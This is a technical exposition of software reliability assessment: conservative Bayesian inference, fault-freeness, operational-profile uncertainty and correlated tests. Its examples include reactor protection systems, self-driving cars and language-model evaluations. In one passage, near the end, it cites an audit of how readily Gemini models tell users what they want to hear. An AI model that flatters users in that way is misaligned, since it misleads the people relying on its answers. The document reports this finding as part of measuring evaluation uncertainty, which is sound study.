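In some of the informal reasoning at Sizewell B, experts who were reasonably confident that the pfd was below 10⁻⁴ would claim only 10⁻³ and treat that as the true value. Bishop and colleagues asked when this is justified. An expert rarely has the evidence to specify a whole prior distribution, but may be able to defend one point on it, such as 99% confidence that the pfd is below some limit. Bishop and colleagues therefore introduced conservative Bayesian inference, which gives the worst conclusion that such a belief allows.

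If an expert has confidence 1 − x before testing that the probability of failure on demand (pfd) is at most y, the most pessimistic prior consistent with this belief puts probability 1 − x on a pfd of exactly y and the remaining x on a pfd of 1. The chance of failure on the next demand is then y(1 − x) + x. For this chance to be no more than 10⁻³, the expert would need to be 99.91% confident that the pfd is at most 10⁻⁴.

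Even a short test helps, because a single success rules out a pfd of 1. An expert who is 99% confident that the pfd is below 5 × 10⁻⁴ must at first allow for a 1.05% chance of failure on the next demand. After 50 failure-free demands, this worst-case chance falls to 0.057%. No amount of further testing can bring it below 0.05%, because the worst-case prior puts the full 99% probability at a pfd of 5 × 10⁻⁴.

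A regulator usually wants to know how confident to be that the pfd is no larger than a required bound b. Suppose the assessor has confidence θ before testing that the pfd is at most ε, where ε < b. If the pfd is p, the chance of n successes is (1 − p)ⁿ. The confidence after the test is the share of this chance, averaged over the prior, that comes from pfds no larger than b. The worst prior therefore makes the contribution from these pfds as small as possible and the contribution from larger pfds as large as possible.

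All of θ belongs to pfds of at most ε. A program at ε is less likely to survive the test than any better one, so the worst prior puts θ there and the good programs contribute θ(1 − ε)ⁿ. The remaining 1 − θ could lie between ε and b, where it would count in the program's favor, so the worst prior puts it above b. Programs just above b are the most likely of the bad ones to survive, and they contribute almost (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ. The assessor's confidence that the pfd is at most b is therefore at least

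θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ].

The corresponding theorem in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* also treats the worst prior as a limit, which other priors approach as the failure probabilities of their bad programs decrease toward b. The formula assumes independent demands, but the paper also extends the method to demands that may be dependent.

Suppose θ is 0.7, ε is 10⁻⁴ and b is 10⁻³. After 1,000 failure-free demands, (1 − ε)ⁿ is 0.905 and (1 − b)ⁿ is 0.368. The good programs contribute 0.7 × 0.905 = 0.633 and the bad ones 0.3 × 0.368 = 0.110, so the confidence is 0.633/0.743, or 85%. Each success multiplies the odds in the program's favor by (1 − ε)/(1 − b), or about 1.0009. The odds start at 7 to 3 and must reach 99 to 1 for 99% confidence, which takes 4,162 failure-free demands. The classical test needs 4,603, so a fairly strong prior belief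 reduces the testing by only about a tenth.

Which prior is worst depends on the question. With the prior behind the 99% figure, the chance of failure on the next demand is 0.99 × 10⁻⁴ + 0.01 × 10⁻³, or 1.09 × 10⁻⁴. Putting the doubtful 30% at a pfd of about 3.7 × 10⁻⁴ instead raises this to 1.33 × 10⁻⁴, because programs with that pfd are much more likely to survive the test than programs with a pfd of 10⁻³. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of self-driving cars, warns that using the worst prior for one question to answer another always gives too optimistic an answer.

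### Programs that may have no faults

If ε is zero, θ is the probability that the program has no faults that could cause an unsafe failure. Bishop and colleagues think experts would find this easier to judge than a tiny probability of failure on demand. An expert might reasonably believe that a simple, formally verified program is correct. The expert would find it much harder to justify believing that a complicated program certainly has faults but fails less than once in a million demands, because people judge the extreme ends of distributions badly.

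Development standards mainly aim to prevent and remove faults, so evidence that a supplier followed one bears more directly on the probability of fault-freeness than on any particular pfd. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, point out that a fault-free program stays safe however long it is used. If a system will meet 10,000 demands in its lifetime, a 90% chance of no failure requires a pfd of about 10⁻⁵. A 90% probability of fault-freeness gives the same assurance, and it still applies if the mix of demands changes, as long as no new kinds of demand appear.

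By the same argument, 90% confidence that aircraft software has no catastrophic faults could satisfy a rule against failures during the life of an aircraft type. The public would still worry about the 10% chance that it has such faults, because it might then fail on one flight in a hundred. A thousand failure-free test flights would practically rule out a failure rate that high, since software with that rate has only about a 0.004% chance of completing them all without failing.

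Together, testing and a belief in fault-freeness can also give better than an even chance that a program will run without failure for as long again as it already has. Strigini and Povyakalo again assume the worst-case pfd for a program that has faults. If an assessor thinks fault-freeness is as likely as not, a program that has survived a year has at least an 83% chance of surviving another, provided that use continues at the same rate. If the assessor's initial probability of fault-freeness is 90%, the chance is at least 97%. This minimum is lower for longer predictions and eventually falls to the initial probability of fault-freeness.

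Testing does little to raise the probability of fault-freeness, because it cannot distinguish a perfect program from one that almost never fails. Bishop and colleagues overlook this in one of their tables. Their expert is 50% sure that the program is fault-free and 90% sure that its pfd is at most 5 × 10⁻⁴. After 1,000 successes, they give a conservative probability of fault-freeness of 67%, but they calculate it with the prior that is worst for the next demand. A prior that puts 40% of the probability just above zero and the last 10% just above 5 × 10⁻⁴ fits the same beliefs and gives 52%.

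Fault-freeness can also help a plant with two protection systems. Littlewood and Rushby's *Reasoning about the Reliability* considers a first channel with a known pfd and a second that is simple enough that it may be perfect. The plant is unprotected only if both fail. At worst, an imperfect second channel fails whenever the first does, so the pfd of the pair is at most the pfd of the first multiplied by the probability that the second is imperfect. With a pfd of 10⁻³ and a 10% chance of imperfection, the result is 10⁻⁴. The multiplication is valid because whether the second channel is perfect does not depend on the demand, whereas the failures of two versions are linked by inputs that are hard for both. The assessor's doubts about the two numbers may still be related, and the paper derives a conservative bound that allows for this from three estimates.

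### Where the assessor's confidence comes from

Someone has to supply θ, and critics can reasonably object that the value is only an opinion. Strigini and Povyakalo share much of this concern. People become good at judging probabilities when they make many predictions and soon learn the outcomes, as weather forecasters and horse-racing bookmakers do, but a software assessor sees few products and almost never learns the true pfd of a reliable one.

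An assessor could try to base θ on a developer's earlier products, or on the share of faults that a verification method usually catches. Both need past products whose faults are fully known, and none exist. Even a product that has passed intense scrutiny and run for decades may contain a fault that nobody has triggered. Strigini and Povyakalo suggest treating such products as "quasi-fault-free", with a pfd that is very small but not zero. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) proposes an experiment to check the reasoning that leads from following a standard, to confidence in fault-freeness, to a prediction of failure-free operation. Counting failures in service would not work, because nobody expects to see any in software of this quality.

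The formula shows how much a wrong θ matters. The table gives the number of failure-free demands needed for 99% confidence in a pfd of at most 10⁻³.

| Confidence before testing (θ) | Belief that the pfd is at most 10⁻⁴ | Belief that the program is fault-free |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6,044 | 5,440 |
| 50% | 5,103 | 4,593 |
| 70% | 4,162 | 3,746 |
| 90% | 2,663 | 2,397 |
| 99% | 0 | 0 |

If one assessor puts θ at 30% and another at 70%, about 1,900 more demands can satisfy both. The bottom row shows a more dangerous case, in which an assessor who is already 99% sure would approve the program without a test. A regulator could guard against overconfidence by capping θ at 50%. With ε at 10⁻⁴, the test would then be 500 demands longer than the classical one.

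No such remedy exists for the strictest requirements. If an assessor is 70% sure that a program is fault-free and then sees it handle 100,000 demands without failure, the assessor can be only 70.002% confident that its pfd is at most 10⁻⁹.

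## When real use differs from the test profile

The calculations so far assume that test demands come in the same proportions as real ones. When the proportions differ, as they did between plants A and B, the pfd changes too, because it is a weighted average. If class i makes up a share pᵢ of real demands and its own pfd is qᵢ, then

pfd = sum over all classes of pᵢ × qᵢ.

If a share d of all demands moves from one class to another, the overall pfd changes by d times the difference between the two classes' pfds. It doesn't change if those pfds are equal.

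In *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 90.9% of the questions correctly in one reading-comprehension benchmark and 55.2% in another. If 10% of a user's questions resemble the harder benchmark and the rest resemble the easier one, GPT-4o fails on about 13% of all the user's questions. If 90% resemble the harder one, it fails on about 41%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90% and 84%, so the same change raises its failure rate only from 11% to 15%. Each user of a language model sends a different mix of requests, which is one reason *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* treats reliability as a property of a model and a user together.

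*Reliability Assessment of Service-based Software under Operational Profile Uncertainty* (Pietrantuono, Popov and Russo, 2020) reviews experiments that disagree about how much errors in the profile matter. In 99.4% of the configurations that Musa studied, the error in the reliability estimate was less than a fifth of the error in the profile, whereas another group found that the two errors grew in proportion. Part of the disagreement may come from differences in how reliable the programs were. Moving a tenth of the demands to another class can raise the pfd by at most 0.1. For a program that fails on one demand in five, that is at most a 50% increase, but for a protection system with a pfd of 10⁻³ it could be a hundredfold increase. Strigini and Littlewood likewise warn that profile errors too small to matter for a claim of 10⁻³ could seriously undermine a claim of 10⁻⁶.

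### A bound for a different mix of demands

Testers don't know the class pfds, but a failure-free test limits their plausible values. If they ran nᵢ demands from class i, the chance of seeing no failures is the product of (1 − qᵢ)^nᵢ over all classes. Bishop and Povyakalo find the combination of class pfds that gives the highest system pfd while keeping this chance at least α, for example 0.05 for 95% confidence.

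Since (1 − q)ⁿ is never greater than e^(−qn), all these combinations satisfy

n₁q₁ + n₂q₂ + … ≤ ln(1/α).

The right-hand side, about 3.0 at 95% confidence, acts as a budget. Raising qᵢ by 0.001 uses up 0.001 × nᵢ of the budget and adds 0.001 × pᵢ to the system's pfd. A unit of budget spent on class i therefore adds pᵢ/nᵢ to the pfd. In the worst case, the whole budget goes to the class with the highest ratio, which is the class with the fewest tests for its frequency. The bound is

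pfd ≤ max(pᵢ/nᵢ) × ln(1/α).

If the test matches real use, pᵢ/nᵢ is 1/N for every class, where N is the total number of tests, and the formula reduces to the usual 3/N.

Bishop and Povyakalo illustrate the bound with 3,000 failure-free demands in five classes. They then suppose that in real use a tenth of all demands moves from class 5 to class 3, which the testers had thought was very rare.

| Class | Tests | Share in the test | Share in real use | Real share divided by tests |
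|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 234 | 7.8% | 7.8% | 0.00033 |
| 2 | 540 | 18% | 18% | 0.00033 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.2% | 10.2% | 0.017 |
| 4 | 720 | 24% | 24% | 0.00033 |
| 5 | 1,500 | 50% | 40% | 0.00027 |

The 95% bound is 0.0010 with the original mix and 0.017 × 3.0 = 0.051 with the new mix, which is 51 times higher. The exact bound for the new mix, without the exponential approximation, is 0.040, about 40 times the original. The approximation always overestimates the bound, which is the safe direction, and it is poor here only because class 3 has so few tests.

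The exact figure is for a program that fails on 39% of class 3 demands and never on any others. Such a program has a 5% chance of passing all six class 3 tests (0.61⁶ = 0.05). Its pfd is 0.002 × 0.39 = 0.0008 under the original mix, which is within the bound, and 0.102 × 0.39 = 0.040 under the new one. Faults do concentrate in particular classes, as the mistyped pressure limit does in pipe breaks, and six tests are too few to rule out a serious one. Still, few engineers would expect a program to fail so often on one class and never on the rest.

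A simpler formula that Ehrenberger published in 2013 misses this danger. It multiplies ln(1/α) by the sum of pᵢ²/nᵢ, which is an average of the ratios pᵢ/nᵢ, weighted by pᵢ, where Bishop and Povyakalo take the largest. In the example it gives about 0.006, less than a sixth of the exact bound. (Bishop and Povyakalo print 0.002, but their own figures for the five classes give 0.006.)

The bound also shows how useful a test for one plant is at another. Suppose a program passes 4,603 demands drawn from plant A's profile, consisting of 4,143 pump breakdowns, 368 rod malfunctions and 92 pipe breaks. Pipe breaks make up 2% of demands at plant A but 30% at plant B, so the 99% bound rises fifteenfold, from 10⁻³ to 0.015. In effect, the test contains only about 307 demands from plant B's profile, made up of all 92 pipe breaks, 153 of the pump breakdowns and 61 of the rod malfunctions. Miller and colleagues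 suggested discarding tests that don't fit a new profile, and Bishop and Povyakalo later proved that this gives a valid confidence bound.

The proof covers changes in each class's share of demands but not changes within a class. If plant B's pipes tend to crack differently from plant A's, the 92 simulated breaks don't represent plant B's pipe breaks, and the bound may be too low. Any class the test left out adds its whole share of real demands to the bound.

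### Extra tests for uncertain classes

Testers who are unsure of a class's frequency can run extra tests in it, which Bishop and Povyakalo call padding. If the class's share might be Δp higher than expected, N × Δp extra tests keep the bound unchanged. In the example, this means 3,000 × 0.1 = 300 extra tests in class 3, or 10% more testing. Class 3 then has 306 tests for a share of 10.2%, the same ratio of tests to share as the other classes originally had.

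The extra tests in class 3 don't help if the additional demands belong to another class. The worst case is then class 1, which has 234 tests. If its share rises from 7.8% to 17.8%, the bound becomes 2.3 times the original, still far less than 40 times. With 300 extra tests in every class, or 1,500 in all, the original bound holds as long as no class's share rises by more than 10 percentage points. If the expected profile was right, these tests lower the bound only from 0.0010 to about 0.0008, whereas 1,500 extra tests run in proportion to the profile would lower it to about 0.0007.

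Guarding against errors in the estimated frequency of very rare classes takes relatively few extra tests. Bishop and Povyakalo suggest setting a minimum number of tests for every class, such as five. With 50 very rare classes, this adds at most 250 tests to the 4,600 or so needed for a pfd of 10⁻³ at 99% confidence. The original bound then holds if each rare class makes up no more than 5/4,600, or about 0.11%, of real demands.

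Testers need many more tests when they know little about the profile. If they know only that no class makes up more than 30% of demands, each class needs 0.3/0.001 × 4.6, or about 1,380 tests, to support the same claim. With ten classes, that is 13,800 tests, three times as many as a known profile requires. If they can set no limit, each class needs as many tests as the whole system would with a known profile.

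### Why the mix turns out differently

Rare events are one source of error, because plants have too little experience of them to estimate their frequency well. Bishop and Povyakalo give the example of a class that testers believe makes up one demand in a million but that could make up one in 10,000. They warn that the bound could then rise by a factor of 100. This applies to very strict claims, such as a pfd of 10⁻⁶ supported by a test of 4.6 million demands. That test contains only about five demands of this class, and the higher frequency could raise the bound to nearly 10⁻⁴. For a claim of 10⁻³ the class hardly matters, because even failing on every such demand would add only 10⁻⁴ to the program's pfd.

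New software has no record of use, but if it controls a physical plant, engineers can use their knowledge of the plant to estimate how often each function will run. Strigini and Littlewood are less confident about such estimates for programs that people operate, because users find unforeseen uses for new functions. Adding a function also changes how often people use the existing ones. Changing a function unrelated to safety can therefore alter the demands on the safety functions, so assessors may have to re-estimate the profile after every change, however minor.

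Test conditions may differ from normal service. Bishop examined field data from a commercial telephone switch whose reliability dropped suddenly after about a tenth of a year of use. He suggests that the switch may have been moving from field trials into full operation. To predict such drops, he used how often each part of the code runs. In his smallest example, a program has a common section and two branches, each ten lines long, and the tests run one branch 99% of the time. If real use splits evenly between the branches, his bound on the failure rate rises 17-fold. This average assumes that every line of code is equally likely to contain a fault. If the fault is certain to be in the neglected branch, the increase is 50-fold.

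Engineers can also measure the profile once the system is in service. Haensel, Adriano and colleagues propose this for self-driving cars that move to a new city in *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020). All the cars report the driving situations they meet, and the manufacturer updates the share pᵢ of each class i and runs more tests if the estimated risk exceeds a limit. Giving each class its own uniform prior, they estimate the pfd as the sum of pᵢ/(tᵢ + 2), where tᵢ is the number of failure-free tests in class i. For Bishop and Povyakalo's example, this estimate rises from 0.0016 to 0.014 when the mix changes.

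The estimate of 0.0016 is already higher than the 95% bound of 0.0010, although an average should normally lie below such a bound. This happens because the method assumes ignorance separately for each class, so the estimate rises as the testers divide the demands more finely. If they treated the same 3,000 demands as one class, the estimate would be 0.0003.

Pietrantuono and colleagues treat the class shares as uncertain too. They represent them with a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over sets of shares that add up to 1, and update it with the number of requests of each class that arrive in service. To try the method, they tested five online language-processing services with 500 requests each, divided equally among the classes, then randomly changed the mix. For a service that splits text into sentences, the test gave a failure probability of 9.0%, but the true probability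 under the new mix was 3.9%. After 2,500 requests in service, the updated estimate was 4.2%. Across the five services, the average error fell from 0.024 to 0.005.

When the mix of requests keeps changing, a long record can be misleading, so Pietrantuono and colleagues compare models that use different lengths of history and choose the one that best predicts the latest requests. This reduced the error further, but not always by enough. After a large change, one language-detection service had a true failure probability of 2.9%. The original test had estimated 18%, and the updated estimate was still 9.4%. The researchers could learn from failures in service because the services fail often and receive thousands of requests. A reactor protection system that meets a demand every two years would provide almost no such data.

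An assessor may not know the new mix of situations exactly but may have reason to think it is no more dangerous than the old one. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, apply conservative Bayesian inference to a self-driving car tested in winter and then used in the same city in summer. Difficult situations make up 14% of driving in winter and 9% in summer, which they use to justify 90% confidence that the car is at least as safe in summer. They also assume 80% confidence that its failure probability is at most 10⁻⁴ per driving situation in each season. Under these assumptions, 1,000 failure-free situations in winter can replace only about 120 in summer. That figure depends on the 90% confidence, but fewer difficult situations don't guarantee fewer failures, because the software may handle summer's difficult situations worse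 than winter's.

### Testing one class more heavily on purpose

Testers who deliberately depart from the operational profile have to weight each class's results by its share of real demands. The same results can then be used for several plants. If testers run 1,000 demands from each of the three classes in the plant example and the software fails only on ten of the pipe breaks, the estimated probability of failure per demand is 0.30 × 0.01 = 0.003 for plant B and 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002 for plant A.

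Strigini and Littlewood describe several reasons for testing some classes more heavily. One is to estimate the pfd more precisely with the same number of tests. The error is smallest when the number of tests in each class is proportional to pᵢ × √(qᵢ(1 − qᵢ)), so frequent and failure-prone classes get the most. For plant B, 1,000 tests would then consist of about 143 pump breakdowns, 857 pipe breaks and no rod malfunctions. This reduces the standard error of the estimate from 0.0017 to 0.0011, which would otherwise take two and a half times as many tests.

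The same allocation would work very badly for a failure-free acceptance test. It includes no rod malfunctions, which make up 20% of plant B's demands, so the bound on the pfd could not be below 0.2 even if all 1,000 demands succeeded. A proportional test with 1,000 failure-free demands gives a 99% bound of 0.0046. Choosing the allocation also requires knowing the class pfds beforehand, which would make the test unnecessary.

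If the profile is known and no failures occur, Bishop and Povyakalo's formula gives the lowest bound when the tests are proportional to the real shares, because taking tests from any class raises its ratio pᵢ/nᵢ. Extra tests of one class are therefore justified only as an addition to the proportional test. They make sense when the class may be more common than expected, or when its failures would do more harm and it needs a stricter requirement of its own.

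It can also allow several plants to share one test. Testing two plants separately for a pfd of 10⁻³ at 99% confidence takes 4,603 demands each, or 9,206 in total.

| Demand class | Tests needed for plant A | Tests needed for plant B | Shared test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump breakdown | 4,143 | 2,302 | 4,143 |
| Control-rod malfunction | 368 | 921 | 921 |
| Pipe break | 92 | 1,381 | 1,381 |
| **Total** | **4,603** | **4,604** | **6,445** |

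The shared test uses the larger number in each row and supports the claim for both plants, provided the demands within each class are alike at both plants. The total for plant B is one higher because of rounding.

### A multi-agent system with an uncertain profile

*More Agents, More Reliable?*, published in November 2026, applies the weighted sum to teams of language-model programs, or agents. The imprecise Dirichlet model described earlier calculates a range for each class's share from a usage log and the weight s of the prior belief. The assessor calculates the pfd at both ends of the range, using low and high estimates of each class's pfd, and reports the result as an interval.

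The case study is a system that looks up chemicals in the European Chemicals Agency's database and reports their official hazard statements. Three models read images of the same page, and the system keeps each hazard statement that a majority report. An answer counts as correct only if the whole set of statements matches the official record. The researchers submitted each of nine substances ten times to each model and excluded three of the 270 calls because of server errors. They assumed that in real use 20% of the substances would have one hazard statement and 80% would have several.

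| System | Failures, one statement | Failures, several statements | Estimated pfd |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 20 | 0 of 70 | 0.05% to 3.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0 of 18 | 7 of 69 | 8.2% to 12.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0 of 20 | 30 of 70 | 33.9% to 37.7% |
| Majority vote, calculated from the three models | | | 3.6% to 6.2% |
| Majority vote, as observed | 0 of 20 | 1 of 70 | 1.2% to 5.0% |

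The calculated figures assume that the models fail independently, that the vote is wrong whenever two models are wrong, and that the voting program fails once in 1,000 demands. The voting system was more reliable than its weakest model but not clearly more reliable than its best one. If the voting program failed on 5% of demands, the system's pfd would be 8.3% to 10.8%, hardly better than Gemini-2.5-Flash alone.

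The study assumed the 20% share, so it never applied the imprecise Dirichlet model to a real log. Instead the researchers varied the share between 5% and 35%, a range about as wide as the model would give after only five logged demands with s = 2. This widened the calculated interval for the majority vote from 2.6 to 3.8 percentage points, making it 2.9% to 6.7%. They conclude that the limited evidence about the models matters more here than the uncertainty about usage. That conclusion holds for this range and for a system whose two class pfds differ by only a few percentage points. If the classes differed as much as GPT-4o's two reading benchmarks, the same uncertainty about usage would add about 11 points to the interval's width.

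The evidence about the models is also weaker than it appears in the table, because ten runs on one substance are not ten independent demands. When the researchers counted each substance once, the interval for the majority vote widened to 4.8% to 40.7%. This overlapped too heavily with the interval for GPT-5-mini, 0.4% to 33.5%, for the data to distinguish the two.

The imprecise Dirichlet model understates the uncertainty about usage in a similar way. If 20 of 100 logged demands belong to a class and s is 2, the model gives a range of 19.6% to 21.6%. This range reflects only how much the choice of prior affects the expected share. A random log of 100 demands could easily contain 20 from a class whose true share is 14% or 27%. An assessor who used the narrow range in Bishop and Povyakalo's formula would run too few extra tests.

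Replacing the assumed 20% with real data would also be difficult, because the study sorts substances by their number of hazard statements, which is part of the answer the system is supposed to find. To sort a log of real requests, an operator would need a feature of the input that predicts this number, such as the size of the molecule.

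## Dependent tests and undetected failures

The formulas for a failure-free test assume that the outcome of one test does not affect the next, and that the oracle detects every failure. The results do not show whether either assumption is wrong, because a run of 4,603 recorded successes could come from tests that were near-copies of one another, or from a program that failed several times without being detected.

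### Why failures cluster

Strigini and Littlewood list several reasons why a failure on one test may make a failure on the next more likely. A program may keep data in memory between runs, and if a failure corrupts the data, the next run starts from bad values. An overloaded computer is more likely to fail, and since an overload usually outlasts a single run, a second failure often follows the first.

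Successive inputs may also be close together. Suppose a protection program reads the pressure ten times a second and, because of the mistyped limit, fails while the pressure is between 145 and 150 units. If the pressure takes three seconds to fall through that band, the program gives 30 wrong answers in a row. A tester who counted every reading as a separate test would record 30 failures from one encounter with one fault. Even where inputs don't share a fault, some situations are harder for programmers to handle correctly, so a failure suggests that the plant has entered one of them.

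In all these cases, failures tend to follow failures (positive correlation). For a given pfd, clustered failures leave longer gaps, so a series of tests is more likely to fall entirely within a gap.

*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* uses a model that Klotz published in 1973 to calculate the effect. Let p be the pfd and λ the chance that a failure follows a failure. In the long run, the program must enter failure clusters as often as it leaves them, so the chance that a failure follows a success is (1 − λ)p/(1 − p). The chance of n successes in a row is then

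(1 − p) × [1 − (1 − λ)p/(1 − p)]ⁿ⁻¹.

If λ equals p, the tests are independent and the formula reduces to (1 − p)ⁿ. The table shows how often a program with a pfd of 10⁻³ would pass a test of 4,603 demands.

| Chance that a failure follows a failure (λ) | Average length of a failure cluster | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 (independent) | 1 demand | 1% |
| 0.5 | 2 demands | 10% |
| 0.9 | 10 demands | 63% |
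| 0.99 | 100 demands | 95% |
| 1 | endless | 99.9% |

When λ is 0.9, the 4,603 demands provide only as much evidence as about 460 independent ones, and the 99% bound on the pfd rises from 10⁻³ to about 10⁻².

Correlation between failures in service makes a prediction that assumes independence too pessimistic. If a program fails on one cycle in 1,000 and the failures are independent, it has a 37% chance of completing a mission of 1,000 cycles without failure. If failures occur at the same rate but in clusters of ten, the chance is 90%. When both the tests and the service demands are correlated, Strigini and Littlewood warn that the prediction may be either too optimistic or too pessimistic.

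### Resetting the system and choosing longer runs

The usual remedy is to define a test run so that successive runs would be independent in real use. For a reactor protection system, one run is a whole demand, so the 30 wrong answers count as one failure. If the system also clears its memory after each demand, no corrupted data can carry over to the next. Strigini and Littlewood call the point at which memory is cleared a renewal point, because the program starts afresh from there.

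Resetting the software between tests does not make the results independent if the inputs are dependent. If testers draw 460 accidents and run each one ten times, a deterministic program that resets will give the same answer all ten times. The 4,600 results then support a pfd of 10⁻², not 10⁻³. A reset can also make the test unrealistic if the real system doesn't reset between demands. If drawing the memory's starting values at random is impractical, testers can use runs that are far apart in a long period of operation.

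Programs that run continuously may have no natural reset. Strigini and Littlewood suggest counting the start of each failure cluster as a single event, provided that the clusters are far apart. This measure suits a satellite that the first failure would destroy, because only the time to the first cluster matters. If each failed cycle instead loses one photograph, the satellite's owner needs to know the total number of failures. Testing with a few long simulated missions is also risky if some missions are much harder on the software than others and nobody knows why, because the simulated missions may all happen to be easy ones.

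Deciding what counts as one run can require much judgment, as with a telephone switch. Testers would like to estimate the probability of failure per call, but each call changes the switch's records of busy lines and charges. One call may prompt another, and an event in a town brings a surge of calls to it. Switches in different regions also receive different traffic. Strictly, the testers would need many separate periods of traffic, drawn at random from all the periods and places in which switches operate.

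Strigini and Littlewood describe how testers avoid this. The number dialed in one call is unlikely to affect whether the next call fails, and any effect should fade quickly, so calls far apart in a long run are practically independent. Testers can treat surges as separate demand classes and let a few configurations represent all regions. Each shortcut relies on an assumption about the switch that needs evidence. For example, engineers can inspect the design to confirm that the switch completely overwrites a call's data when the call ends. They should also look for exceptions, since a switch in an area with a two-digit code may behave differently from one in an area with a three-digit code.

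### What doubt about independence costs

An assessor may have good reasons to believe that tests are independent without being certain. Kizito Salako and Xingyu Zhao calculated the effect of this doubt in two 2022 papers, the one above that uses Klotz's model and *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*. The assessor assigns a probability φ that the tests are positively correlated, and Salako and Zhao then apply conservative Bayesian inference.

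As before, θ is the assessor's confidence before testing that the pfd is at most ε, and b is the required bound. The worst case assigns the doubt φ to programs with a pfd just above b and a λ of 1. Such a program fails either on every demand or on none, so it passes a test of any length with probability 1 − b. If negative correlation is left out and φ is no more than 1 − θ, the confidence that the pfd is within b after n successes is at least

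θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ − φ)(1 − b)ⁿ + φ(1 − b)].

The last term does not shrink as n grows, so further testing cannot remove the doubt. The table uses the earlier example, with θ = 70% and b = 10⁻³.

| Failure-free demands | Tests certainly independent, ε = 10⁻⁴ | 5% doubt, ε = 10⁻⁴ | 5% doubt, program may be fault-free (ε = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 85% | 82% | 83% |
| 4,162 | 99% | 90% | 93% |
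| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 84% | 93% |
| 46,000 | over 99.9% | 12% | 93% |

In the third column, confidence rises, peaks at about 3,800 demands and then falls, because a long run of successes eventually becomes evidence for the worse program. After 46,000 demands, a program with a pfd of 10⁻⁴ has only a 1% chance of having had no failures, whereas the all-or-nothing program has a 99.9% chance.

Salako and Zhao found the same pattern for a nuclear protection system with a required pfd of 10⁻⁴. They considered three assessors who were initially 60%, 63% and 83% confident that the system met the requirement, and who each gave a 5% chance to positive correlation between test results and 5% to negative. When the assessors assumed independence, their confidence approached certainty as successes accumulated. When they allowed for correlation, their confidence eventually fell toward zero, though the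 most confident assessor's results stayed close to those under independence for longest. Negative correlation made no visible difference, because a program whose failures and successes tend to alternate is unlikely to produce a long run of successes.

In the second reactor example, the assessor is 70% confident that the system has no faults. Confidence then never falls, but it levels off at θ/(θ + (1 − b)φ). This limit is 93% with a 5% doubt, and raising it to 99% would require reducing the doubt to about 0.7%.

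For self-driving cars, Salako and Zhao set b at 10⁻⁸ fatal events per mile, roughly the rate for human drivers in the United States, and ε at 10⁻¹⁰. They assume the software has faults because it relies on machine learning, and failure-free miles eventually reduce confidence. A few failures can help, because a failure followed by a success rules out the all-or-nothing program, and enough failure-free miles afterward can bring confidence close to certainty. Failures on consecutive miles require more driving than the same number of isolated failures. If the doubt φ is as large as θ, isolated failures leave the worst-case confidence at zero, however far the cars then drive.

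The idea that a failure could make a car more trustworthy rests on the extreme case of dependence, λ = 1. If outcomes were still this dependent in service, a program that had succeeded once would never fail, and its pfd would greatly overstate the danger. If only the tests are correlated, the danger is real. This could happen, for example, because the generator produces only easy demands or the oracle cannot detect the failures. Salako and Zhao give both as possible explanations of a clean record. They advise assessors to look for evidence that rules such explanations out, since running more of the same tests cannot.

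Doubt about independence matters little in a short test, as the first row of the table shows, or when it is tiny compared with the 1% of probability that 99% confidence leaves over. After 100,000 failure-free tests, the 99% bound with ε at 10⁻⁵ is 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ if the tests are certainly independent, but a doubt of only 0.35% raises it to 0.1, about 2,000 times higher. A known, mild correlation has much less effect. Salako and Zhao cite 1996 work by Chen and Mills in which moderate correlation gave bounds similar to those for independent tests. In Klotz's model, a λ of 0.1 reduces the test's value by only about a tenth.

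### Nine thousand responses to ninety prompts

Evaluators of language models often ask the same question many times, because a model can answer it differently each time. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) tested four models on about 90 prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories such as fraud and weapons. At temperature zero, the setting that makes a model's output least random, each model answered each prompt 100 times, giving 9,000 responses per model. Broadwater treated every response as an independent trial with some probability of failure, but acknowledged that correlation would make the uncertainty estimates too optimistic.

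A demand is a prompt drawn from real use, so the 9,000 responses cover only 90 independent demands. If a model always gives the same response to a prompt, the other 99 runs add no information. If a model had passed all 9,000 trials, treating them as independent would give a 99% bound of 0.05% on its failure probability, while counting only the 90 prompts would give 5%.

In practice, the correct figure lies between these extremes and depends on the intraclass correlation ρ, which measures how much more alike responses to the same prompt are than responses to different prompts. With m responses to each prompt, N responses are worth about

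N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of how readily Google's Gemini models tell users what they want to hear, measured a ρ of 0.171. Its 8,830 responses to 350 prompts were worth about 1,716, which made the published error margins about 2.3 times too narrow. If Broadwater's prompts had the same ρ, the 9,000 responses would be worth about 500, and even unlimited repetition of the 90 prompts could not raise this above about 530.

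Broadwater handled the problem better when comparing temperatures, calculating the error margins by resampling whole prompts instead of single responses. From the same data, Broadwater predicts about 19,500 failures per 100,000 queries for Google's Gemma 3N E4B, which failed on 19.5% of responses, and about 7,800 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which failed on 7.8%. These forecasts are less reliable because they hold only if users send requests like the 90 prompts, in the same proportions.

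Broadwater also argues that asking each prompt only three times hides differences between models. On that shorter test, the two models scored 0.978 and 0.989 out of 1. Repetition helps identify prompts on which a model fails occasionally, but it does not change the expected failure rate. Every failure loses at least half a point, so a score of 0.978 means that at most 4.4% of responses failed. The gap between that and 19.5% is too large for the number of repetitions to explain, so a difference in scoring probably explains most of it.

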